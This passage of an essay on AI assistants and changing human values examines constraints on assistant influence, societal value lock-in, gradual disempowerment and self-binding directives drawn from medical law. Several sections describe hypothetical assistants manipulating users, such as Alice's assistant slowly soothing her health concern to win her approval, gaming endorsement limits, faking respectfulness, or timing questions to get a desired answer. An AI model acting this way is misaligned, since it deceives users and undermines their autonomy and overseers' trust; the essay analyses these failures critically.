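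| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it must protect their future options |

The model also separates the AI's actions from the way the product presents information and options. Designers control the presentation, so the separation helps distinguish influence the AI learned from influence they built in.

The formula for reflective endorsement is:

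J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole course of events, including changes in the person's preferences and beliefs, and θ_T is the person's preference state at the final time T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is at time T with what happened, and is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. The constraint doesn't count the person's earlier preferences, so an AI can meet it by changing the person into someone who approves, as Alice's assistant did.

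Three of the other constraints do little to stop it. Alice's cravings at first conflict with her concern for her health, so soothing that concern away counts as an improvement in inner coherence. Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from telling her that her diet is harmless, but it covers only factual errors, not how much she minds being ill. Empowerment might help early on, because poor health would limit what she can do later. But its protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident about what she wants, and her wants are easy to predict once she is content and orders the same burger every night.

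Bounded influence offers more protection. It limits the distance Δ(t) between the average preference state under the AI's policy and the average under the baseline. This distance must not exceed δ_max at any time t, and its sum over time must not exceed a budget B. Suppose Alice's concern for her health is measured from 0 to 10, and each week the assistant moves it another 0.1 below the baseline. If δ_max is 2 and the budget is large enough, the assistant has to stop after 20 weeks. The small weekly changes add up because the distance is always measured from the baseline, not from Alice's level of concern the week before.

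Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits distance, so a sudden shift of two points would also pass. A lasting change uses up some of the budget at every step, so even a small change that Alice had wanted from the start would eventually exceed it.

An AI could still produce the approval it needs within these limits. If Alice's verdict depends on a single point of concern, the assistant can change the verdict without coming near δ_max. Because the limits compare averages, a policy that was equally likely to leave Alice terrified or indifferent might also match the baseline. If designers chose another assistant that soothes its users as the baseline, the measured distance could be close to zero.

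Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. If that period included Alice's first day, her horror at what she would become would count. The designers would then have to weigh her horror against her later contentment, which is the problem Pettigrew's weighted average was meant to solve.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with norms for its role rather than with a person's preferences. Preferences change, and when someone comes to care about something new, their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. The norms would be like the standards by which people judge a doctor or a teacher. The assistant would still learn what each user wants, but the norms would govern how it uses that knowledge.

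They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When options can't be ranked, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It can put a person's values ahead of their immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help a user harm someone.

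Such an assistant could point out to Derek that he keeps putting off his ambition, help him find out how working poets live, and suggest that he try living that way for a month. It would then take his dislike of the life seriously. It could remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask whether she had changed her mind. The assistant doesn't have to calculate which self's scores should count in either case.

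Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach still has to distinguish acceptable changes from manipulation, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how. They leave the full set of norms for society to decide. Their approach relies more on judgement than Constructive Alignment does, and it sets no measured limit on how far a person may change. That makes it easier to apply to a conversation but harder to check over a year. An annotator can see that a reply pressures Alice, but probably can't see that a reassuring reply is part of a gradual change.

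Training can also undermine role norms. If annotators reward answers that seem respectful and honest, the model may learn to seem respectful and honest without being so, just as it can learn to flatter. Role norms would therefore work better alongside an independent check on how users change.

### What people have tried

Companies already use objectives similar to some of these. Many recommenders choose content for its short-term results, though some also predict long-term ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested planning further ahead as a way to reduce clickbait. The test involved real users, but its success doesn't show that the longer horizon protected their values.

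Natural-shifts reward resembles the method that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used on simulated users in their 2022 recommender study. For constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability, the 2024 paper offers only small worked examples, in which the designer already knows every cognitive state the person could reach and how each action would change the person's state. The paper expresses doubt that developers would want to use unambiguous desirability, because it is so cautious. Kanwal and Tran report no trial of Constructive Alignment. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and anyone running a trial would first have to settle these questions.

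Role norms are the closest to everyday use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train chatbots on annotators' judgements of whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, and that these judgements are about what makes a good answer, not what the annotators want for themselves. Another method, constitutional AI, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Millions of people use chatbots trained in these ways. But a judgement of a single answer is little evidence of how a year of such answers affects someone's values.

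## Whether a society's values should be steered, fixed or left to drift

The chatbot that answers Alice for a year also answers millions of other people. If it nudges each of them slightly in the same direction, they may not notice a change in themselves, but their society can end up with different values.

Ordinary influences on people's values mostly don't add up, because they push in different directions. One person has a strict grandmother, another reads a persuasive novel, and a third moves to a city. Suppose values lie on a scale, and each of a million people gets a push of 0.1 in a random direction. The pushes largely cancel out, and the average typically moves by about 0.0001. If the same pushes all go one way, the average moves by 0.1, a thousand times as far.

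Churches, schools and television have also pushed many people's values in the same direction, but people could usually weigh one against another. If the same few AI models tutor children, help write sermons and advise voters, influences that used to check one another will have a common source. Conversations with an assistant are also private, which makes it harder for people to compare what they were told.

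Tomašev and colleagues model a version of this in which every assistant is partly tied to one fixed set of values chosen by its developer. Two groups live in circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and the developer's values sit at 0. People learn from their circumstances at rate w, and the assistant pulls them towards the developer's values with strength c. If the groups have no contact with each other, the first group settles at

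w / (w + c)

and the second at the same distance below zero. When the pull is as strong as the learning, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Half the difference between them has disappeared, though they have never met. The experiments with biased writing assistants support such a pull only for single issues and short periods.

### The case against fixing today's values

One way to prevent such a shift would be to hold a society's values where they are. In the extreme case, called societal lock-in, the society can no longer revise them. The obvious objection is that every earlier generation would have locked in something terrible. Europeans who fixed their values in 1500 would have kept serfdom, judicial torture and the burning of heretics, and most of them would have seen no mistake. The present generation is very unlikely to be the first with nothing left to correct. Ammann, who proposed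 the criterion of legitimate value change, borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about morality that they should protect their ability to change their minds.

AI could fix a society's values in place without anyone intending it. Developers train models on judgements that people made at a particular time, and those judgements don't update automatically. For example, a chatbot trained in 1780 on the opinions of propertied Englishmen would help people write letters and settle disputes, but it would also describe abolishing slavery as extreme to anyone who asked about it.

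A chatbot from 1780 would still influence the models of 1830, even though developers retrain their models often and would have replaced it by then. The people judging its successor's answers would have grown up with it, and much of the new training text would have been written with its help. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit gives a harmless example of this kind of feedback loop in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea it got from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending how much glue to use. A bad moral judgement could spread the same way, and it is harder to spot.

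Even a partial hold on values has a drawback if the world keeps changing. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people's values lag behind their circumstances, and an assistant multiplies the delay by 1 + α/λ, where α is its pull towards a user's recorded values and λ is the speed at which the record updates. The two are equal at the model's default settings, so the delay doubles.

The effect is larger if institutions follow public opinion, because people who change slowly then also slow the change in their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn, then by the model's equations a society without assistants changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce, and one with the default assistants changes at a third of that pace.

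### Writing values down too early

Values can also become narrower. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone with rich, half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to follow that version instead. For example, a woman might take up walking because she likes the woods and wants to stay healthy, then buy a step counter. A year later, she is pacing round her kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000 steps.

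Ammann draws on Nguyen's related account of "value collapse" to explain why such a change is hard to undo. What people value directs their attention, and an explicit measure sharply narrows it. A university that values good grades becomes less likely to notice curiosity or wisdom, and so less likely to notice that grades leave them out. People normally get their values slightly wrong at first and improve them by running into things they had overlooked. An explicit measure makes those encounters rarer, so its omissions go uncorrected.

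AI would speed this up by applying the measure more thoroughly. Someone reading job applications for a firm may realise from a strange one that the firm needs a quality missing from its list of criteria. An AI that screens applications against the list would reject that applicant, and nobody at the firm would learn that it needs that quality. Ammann gives a similar example in which George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant optimises for his existing tastes, he is less likely to find a hobby that would give him new ones.

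Ammann accepts that writing values down doesn't always narrow them and can be useful. Grades let a university compare students across subjects as different as maths and history. Critics can also attack a published list of principles, whereas an unwritten prejudice can last for centuries because nobody has to defend it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders can audit the written principles some developers use in training, and ask the developer to revise them. The danger of narrowing values therefore depends on whether anyone who can change the list still considers what it leaves out. The argument that value collapse occurs rests on examples, and nobody knows how common it is.

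### An assistant that loosens its hold

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed what they call adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens whenever a user's values fall behind their circumstances:

rate of change of α = −η α ‖V − E‖² + κ(α* − α)

V stands for the user's values and E for the values that would suit the user's circumstances. The further apart V and E are, the faster the assistant's pull α falls, at a speed set by η. Once V catches up with E, α returns to its usual level α* at a speed set by κ. In a simulation of a sudden social change, an assistant with a fixed, strong pull kept its user's values outdated, while one with an adaptive pull allowed them to change. But because the adaptive assistant's record still held the old values, it later pulled the user back towards them. The record also has to update faster during the change.

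The proposal assumes that adapting values to circumstances is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model can't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that a strong attachment to past values might protect people while a society is eroding human rights. If a government strips a minority of its rights and makes life hard for anyone who objects, adopting the government's values would make life easiest. A decent person's values would then look badly out of date, and the assistant would do less to preserve them just when preserving them would help. Anyone building such an assistant would first have to estimate E, which in practice means deciding in which direction people's values ought to change.

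### The case against leaving values to drift

Serfdom and the burning of heretics ended without anyone managing society's values as a whole, which seems to favour leaving them alone. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this worked only because natural selection removed harmful cultures, a safeguard that has since disappeared. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that selection shapes cultures much as it shapes species. Groups copy one another's habits, and groups with ruinous habits die out or are replaced by their neighbours. Selection works only if there are many different cultures, the bad ones fail, and customs and circumstances change no faster than failure can remove mistakes.

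According to Hanson, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single elite culture has come to dominate the nations. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists push for changes that have little to do with a culture's survival, and cultures hardly ever die. Technology and business methods still face tests, because one firm can try something new by itself. But norms about marriage, children and schooling mostly don't, because a family that departs from them has to live among people who disapprove.

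Some critics object to the word "drift" because they think elites deliberately spread a definite worldview. But activists can each pursue a goal without anyone aiming for their combined effect.

Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, that innovation will stop, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish will dominate within a few centuries. He says these groups double every twenty years, which would multiply their numbers about a thousandfold in two hundred years.

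*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, agrees that modern culture is badly adapted and getting worse but doubts the forecast. Hanson's claim about innovation relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going. He doubted that it would arrive in time, but that doubt has looked steadily weaker as AI has progressed. Even if AI did keep innovation going, norms about marriage and children would remain as untested as before.

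A bigger difficulty is that selection may reward bad values. Hanson calls a culture maladaptive if it tends to die out, which is different from being bad. Many cultures that survived harsher centuries kept slaves and lived by conquest, and those habits may have helped them survive. Hanson answers that a lineage has to continue if it is to achieve anything else in the long run. That makes survival necessary for a good culture, but it doesn't make survival a measure of how good a culture is.

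*Considerations on Cultural Drift* also finds Hanson's position circular. He wants to save parts of modern culture, such as its respect for truth-seeking, from being selected away, but on his own account the refusal to let selection decide caused the trouble. His possible remedies are also grim. Splitting the world into small, insular groups would slow innovation, and restoring selection through more poverty, war and disease would cause obvious harm. In October 2026, Hanson wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find some way to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation.

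### A culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover. They called this gradual disempowerment. Their argument about culture starts from the fact that every idea has so far needed human brains to carry it.

Kulveit's later essay gives an example of what that has prevented. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody holds the belief today, because it ruined the community that held it. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly for the same reason. But it can kill every member of a species it infects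 only occasionally and still spread among its main hosts.

If AI systems come to write, read and pass on most ideas, humans could be in the position of that second species. Kulveit expects the successful ideas to be those that lead people to devote large amounts of resources to spreading them, which he thinks is more likely than mass self-destruction. His examples include the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors, and a culture that keeps restricting people's freedom in order to prevent harm. Votes and property wouldn't protect people, who would use both to further the idea, just as the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. People would probably feel fine about the change, and would describe it as moral progress.

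One reader of the essay replied that most of the world's ideas have never depended on the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another asked why ideas that don't need humans should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. That is a fair correction to the comparison with a germ. But indifferent ideas could still do a lot of damage if they compete for people's money and attention and nothing penalises those that take too much.

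*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the central point, that culture has had to keep people economically productive and won't have to once AI makes their labour obsolete. But it argues that these paths to disempowerment still depend on the AI being misaligned. An aligned assistant would presumably warn its user about a parasitic ideology. This is a good answer for someone who would be horrified by the ideology, but it helps less once the person has come to accept it, because people disagree about what alignment requires when a person's values have changed.

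Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes the loss of influence worse. They leave out that people interpret what is happening to them, organise against it, and sometimes resist simply because they feel pushed. He expects serious social conflict before AI advances as far as the scenarios suppose. That seems right about lost jobs and surveillance, which people can see and resent. But cultural influence can change what people resent, and Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes attachment, which could weaken resistance.

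### Steering and the long reflection

The remaining option is to choose a direction deliberately, or at least to gain time to choose one. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and owed much to a particular campaign that might have failed. If so, a society can't count on good values arriving by themselves. MacAskill also argues that advanced AI could make whichever values happen to prevail permanent, because software doesn't age and developers can copy it exactly. He would like humanity to keep many moral views alive and, ideally, to undertake a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what is good before doing anything irreversible.

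MacAskill has continued this work at Forethought, an organisation that researches how to navigate very rapid AI progress. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes several ways events this century could fix the course of the future, including AI-enforced institutions and new beings designed to hold chosen values. In a companion essay, he and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, and put more hope in bargaining between people who still disagree. If they are right, a long reflection would need rules for dividing up the future as well as good debate.

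The main objection is that whoever runs the reflection shapes its result. Somebody has to decide who takes part, which arguments count as manipulation, which AI systems summarise the discussion and when it is over. If support for a view is 55% in one decade and 45% in the next, the end date alone could decide the question. The order in which a person learns things can also change what she endorses, and a society can learn things in far more orders than one person can.

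According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, most national attempts to engineer culture have failed, often with terrifying consequences. The essay also quotes a scholar of Catalan on an attempt that succeeded, in which France suppressed its regional languages so thoroughly that many grandparents and grandchildren no longer share a language.

A long reflection would also need protection from anyone who wanted to end it early, but an authority strong enough to stop others from locking in their values could lock in its own. A movement like China's Cultural Revolution might take hold halfway through the reflection and use AI to make itself permanent. MacAskill recognises part of this problem. He calls it the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

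Defenders of a planned process can point out that even without a plan, a few companies have some control over people's values, because they already decide how the most popular assistants talk about right and wrong. The objection is therefore a better argument for dividing control of the process and making its early conclusions easy to reverse than for having no process.

### Telling progress from harmful drift

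Suppose that by 2060 most people believe AI systems deserve property and votes, and begin granting them both. People who see history as a steady widening of moral concern may call this the next step after abolition. Kulveit, who predicted that disempowerment would be described in such terms, could see it as a case of disempowerment. Hanson, who has long been optimistic about AI descendants, might mainly ask whether the resulting culture would last.

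The widening of moral concern partly reflects how people count it. *The Narrowing Circle* argues that they count each expansion as progress and define the exclusions away. Ancient societies owed duties to gods, spirits and sacred places, and modern ones have dropped nearly all of them. Modern people reply that there was nobody there to wrong. That may well be true, but whether the change was progress then depends on a claim about what exists.

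| Change | Read as progress | Read as harmful drift | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have fewer children | They are freer to choose their lives | The culture can't replace its members | Whether people end up with as many children as they wanted |
| People care more about outsiders | They have learned that outsiders matter | Wealth and safety have made generosity cheap | Whether the concern survives hard times |
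| People give wealth and votes to AI systems | They have recognised that AIs can be wronged | Ideas that spread through AI have won | Whether people who don't use AI reach the same view |

The second row is the easiest to study, because wealth and safety have varied so much. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, in which people who grow up with scarcity value conformity and security more, and people who grow up with stability value autonomy more. In his October 2026 post *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson imagines giving many elites from 1700 today's wealth, technology and knowledge. If they soon adopted modern values, modern people would have less reason to think themselves more virtuous. But this would not show that modern values were mistaken, because safety may help people notice things that fear had kept them from seeing.

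Agreement between societies is good evidence of progress only if they reached it separately. Some philosophers treat the spread of liberal values across cultures as a sign that people have discovered moral truths. But many countries copied the most powerful ones, which *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests is also why people all over the world wear suits and play football. Testimony from people who suffered under the old norm is harder to explain away. Former slaves could compare slavery with freedom, and they did not ask to go back. Such testimony helps less when the change has altered the values of the people it harms, as in the cases that worry Kulveit.

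Better evidence would not end the disagreement, because the camps judge a culture by different standards. If births fell while people became more satisfied with their lives, Hanson would still see a culture that was dying out, and many reformers would see a success. Evidence could do more to settle whether AI caused a change in values. Researchers would need to start recording people's values now, before the same few systems advise nearly everyone and no comparison group is left. They would need to include communities that use different assistants and some that use none, and follow them for decades.

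## When an earlier self may bind a later one

In the first version of the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice wants a burger that she had instructed her assistant to refuse her. The assistant has to answer her right away, though researchers may need decades to find out what assistants do to a society's values. Her instruction doesn't bind her if she can cancel it with one sentence, but if she can never cancel it, her earlier self will control her diet for good. A workable rule lies somewhere in between, and how hard cancelling should be depends on what has changed since she gave the instruction.

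### Five minutes or thirty

Decision theorists have mostly studied self-binding in cases of temptation. In Pettigrew's social media example, the person's rankings of time online, from best to worst, are:

| Time | If they log on | If they stay off |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes |
| 1:05 | Thirty minutes, five minutes, none | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes |
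| 1:31 | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes | Five minutes, none, thirty minutes |

Someone who always does what they most want at that moment will log on for five minutes and then stay for thirty. They ranked that outcome last at one o'clock, and they rank it last again at 1:31.

In sophisticated choice, a person predicts what they will do later and treats it as a fact. If they know that logging on will lead to thirty minutes online, they choose between thirty minutes and none, and stay off. This avoids the worst outcome but also gives up the best one.

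Binding adds an earlier step, in which the person installs an app at 12:59 that will log them off after five minutes, so they can then log on safely. Suppose they score five minutes online at 10, none at 6 and thirty at 0. Sophisticated choice gets them 6, by staying offline. The app gets them 10, minus something for its price and the trouble of installing it, so it is worth installing if those take off less than 4.

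With resolute choice, the person needs no app. They plan at 1:00 to log off after five minutes, and at 1:05 they do so even though they would now rather stay. This gets them the full 10, but it is hard to say why rationality should require it of someone who has come to prefer thirty minutes. Pettigrew asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip. On a weaker theory, people should stick only to plans they would consider best at every stage. That doesn't help here, because no plan is best at both 1:00 and 1:05.

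Alice could use any of these methods. She could eat before she gets tired, because she knows what she will order otherwise, or she could resolve to order the salad. She could also bind herself by telling the assistant to refuse her, but this only works if the assistant does refuse.

Binding seems right for temptation because the person who installs the app at 12:59 will be glad of it at 1:31. When a change in values lasts, the earlier preference doesn't return, so this reason for binding doesn't apply. Suppose a man of twenty-five tells an assistant never to help him adopt a child, then wants to adopt one at thirty-five. If the assistant refuses, it serves a preference that he no longer has and may never have again. One can give past selves some weight in a decision and still deny that they may take options away.

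Many philosophers hold that removing an option someone would have chosen makes that person less autonomous. Pettigrew points out that on this view the app reduces the autonomy of the 1:05 self, unless autonomy belongs to the whole person over time. In that case, installing the app may be a way of running one's own life. The idea that autonomy belongs to the whole person is easier to accept when the person endorses the arrangement for all but half an hour.

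The assistant may also struggle to tell a passing craving from a real change of mind, because both can produce the same message. Medicine has had to make rules for conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes, often with far more at stake.

### Margo and the Jehovah's Witness

An advance directive is a patient's instructions for their care if they become unable to make medical decisions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of following these instructions even when the patient now seems to want something else. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that we let people make decisions that are bad for them so that they can shape their lives by their own values. Someone who cares about the shape of their whole life will also care how it ends, so they need the power to decide that in advance, which he calls precedent autonomy.

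Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Ulysses made a similar request when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. If the man begs while he is of sound mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, they should withhold it, at least if he would recover his reason and be appalled to have received it. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. For Dworkin, the man's plea cancels his earlier decision only if he still has the capacity to direct his own life.

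This gives little support to Alice's instruction. A craving is not derangement, and Dworkin says giving in to great temptation can be an exercise of autonomy. By his reasoning, her request for a burger replaces her earlier instruction.

Dworkin's later book *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. A medical student who met her described her as "one of the happiest people I have known" (recounted in Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has an infection that doctors could easily cure.

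Dworkin would follow the directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences, and critical interests, in having what one values come about. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and others can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's interest in enjoying her days is experiential, but her wish not to end her life with dementia reflected a critical interest. Dworkin thinks this remains her most important interest even though she can no longer understand it.

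The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sides with the present patient. In 1986 she argued that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so it is too late to serve interests the patient no longer has. She added that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that the patient is a different person from the one who wrote the directive, who then has no right to govern the patient. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. The sailor's boat is a good reply to the claim that nobody can serve a past interest, but keeping the boat in repair harms no one, whereas following Margo's directive would lead to a contented woman's death.

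Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a middle position. She separates the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organise a visit but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks such a patient's present values have authority, and that her carers should help her act on them. Margo's case then depends on whether she still values anything or only enjoys things. Jaworska has also argued, in unpublished work, that even if a patient only enjoys things, her interest in surviving can outweigh an earlier wish for a fitting end, because a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life.

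Alice can reason, remember and care about things, which puts her well above any threshold in this debate. So even Dworkin's argument doesn't justify the assistant in treating her new request as invalid.

The philosopher Govert den Hartogh draws a distinction that is more useful for her. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) quotes his comparison with the biblical Saul, who became Paul. Saul revoked his old values when he converted, so they no longer counted, whereas a person with dementia is no longer aware of their old values but hasn't revoked them. The Alice whose assistant soothed her for months is somewhere between the two. She was always able to reconsider how much her health mattered, but she never did. Unlike Margo, she can still look at her old instruction and decide whether she rejects it, although the soothing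 may affect her answer.

### The Dutch case

In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with the disease, and two of her brothers had died of it. When doctors diagnosed her in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. She updated it in 2015, but the new version asked for euthanasia "when I think the time is right".

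Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. She roamed the corridors at night looking for her husband, cried a great deal, and told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. After a month Arends began the euthanasia procedure, and two independent doctors agreed that the case met the legal requirements. Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. Mrs Cornel half rose during the injection, and her family held her down while Arends finished.

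The official bodies that examined the case disagreed. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report that a review committee found the directive too ambiguous and thought Mrs Cornel might have been resisting. A disciplinary court gave Arends a warning. A criminal court acquitted Arends because it found that Mrs Cornel's conversations with her doctors and family had made her meaning clear, and that she could not have confirmed her wish for euthanasia once she no longer understood what it was.

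In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and set out when a doctor may act on such a request:

- The patient must have asked in writing for euthanasia specifically for a time when advanced dementia prevents them from expressing their will. Doctors may use other evidence of what the patient meant to interpret the wording.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Dementia alone can cause such suffering.
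- The doctor must not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition is not the one described in the request.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of the usual one.

The court also set aside the disciplinary warning. However, the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) notes that the rulings had no legal effect on the parties, because the appeal served only to clarify the law.

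The law therefore gives the earlier self less power than Dworkin would. Asscher and van de Vathorst point out that the patient's earlier and present interests must both favour euthanasia, so a doctor could not lawfully end the life of someone as happy as Margo, whatever she had signed. But they think the directive should morally prevail even then. Others think the court went too far, and *Mutatis mutandis*, a legal critique, calls both rulings fundamentally flawed. Many doctors remain unwilling to act on such directives. Before the trial, 220 of them placed newspaper advertisements saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it. *Unfolding Hidden Narratives* (2025) describes euthanasia in advanced dementia as highly exceptional.

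### Asking in advance to be overruled

Psychiatry offers a closer comparison with Alice, because the patient's state of mind is temporary and they have often been through it before. In a self-binding directive, someone who is well consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment during a crisis, when they expect to refuse it. People with bipolar disorder are obvious candidates, since they may reject treatment during a manic episode and regret refusing after they recover.

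Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with the condition. Asked whether a self-binding statement was a good idea, 77% said definitely or probably yes. Of the 565 who also gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against. Among those in favour, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Many had been in hospital (62%), some under compulsion (34%).

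Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date, and 26 said that their thinking during an episode is still valid. One person wrote that mania made them happy and productive, but expected a psychiatrist to pressure them to include it in the directive.

The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of recipients completed it, and people already interested in planning ahead were more likely to answer. The question also began by saying that some people think such statements are a good idea. And since people in a severe episode are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire, most answers presumably came from people who were well, as they would be when writing such a statement. But these people have repeatedly been both well and ill, so they know more about both states than Mrs Cornel could have known about dementia.

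*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the rules in three legal systems. The Netherlands has a specific law, which requires an independent doctor to confirm that the person has the mental capacity to write the directive. The directive must describe the circumstances that trigger treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it. German law doesn't let people authorise their own future compulsion. England and Wales have no specific law either, but under a proposed model a person could ask in advance to be assessed when certain symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree to any admission.

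Scholten and colleagues regard overruling a refusal as impermissible when the person has capacity, so in their view a change of mind cancels the directive if the person still has capacity. Gergel and colleagues call a proposal to enforce directives regardless of capacity the most controversial model, and most of their respondents seemed to assume that they would be overruled because they had lost capacity. The hard cases come early in an episode, when treatment might do the most good but it is unclear whether the person has lost capacity.

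There is little evidence on how self-binding directives work in practice. Dutch law has allowed them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives: an interview study* (van Melle et al., 2023) reports that very few people complete one and that compulsory care is rarely based on one. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which is too long for early intervention. Critics have called the wider law a "bureaucratic monster", according to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025).

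### Rules for a standing instruction

Under medicine's rule, an assistant could never hold Alice to an earlier decision, because she never loses capacity. But medicine requires loss of capacity partly because doctors can confine people and inject them. If an assistant declines to order a burger, Alice only has to call the restaurant herself, much as she would if she had deleted the app. This is a good reason to let people bind themselves through an assistant without a finding of incapacity, as long as they can easily get what they want some other way. The reason is weaker if the assistant also controls Alice's bank card and front door.

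The medical cases most strongly support a narrow scope. Mrs Cornel's ambiguous sentence led to years of litigation, and Dworkin holds that only an actual decision about the circumstances counts, not a guess based on how someone used to live. So Alice's instruction should state which requests the assistant will refuse and when, and whether her birthday is an exception. The assistant should not infer a standing instruction from months of remarks about wanting to lose weight. It should also stop refusing if her situation no longer matches the one she had in mind, for example if her doctor tells her to eat more.

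Whether the instruction should bind her also depends on her state when she gave it. In cases of temptation, the earlier self is the calm one, but a person with an eating disorder might panic and tell an assistant to refuse every meal above 300 calories. Dutch law deals with this by checking capacity when the person writes the directive. An assistant can't assess capacity reliably, but it could delay strict instructions by a day and refuse dangerous ones altogether.

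An expiry date addresses the worry about outdated directives. Alice's instruction could lapse after three months unless she renews it, so if she has changed her mind for good, she can let it end. This would not have worked for Mrs Cornel, whose dementia meant she could not have renewed her directive in 2016. A directive that lapsed when she lost capacity would have been useless. Alice can renew hers, but an assistant that gains from her contentment might ask her when she is likely to say no. Setting the date and wording of the renewal question when she first gives the instruction would prevent that.

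A waiting period before she can revoke the instruction has almost no medical precedent, since a capable patient's change of mind counts immediately. The social media example supports having one. Suppose Alice's cravings usually pass within two hours. If she asks to cancel the instruction at nine in the evening and the assistant asks her again at nine the next morning, a craving will have gone, but a real change of mind will probably remain. The wait must be longer than the temptation, but short enough that it does her little harm if she has sincerely changed her mind. She should also have to confirm the request after the wait, because otherwise one evening's craving would cancel the next day's instruction.

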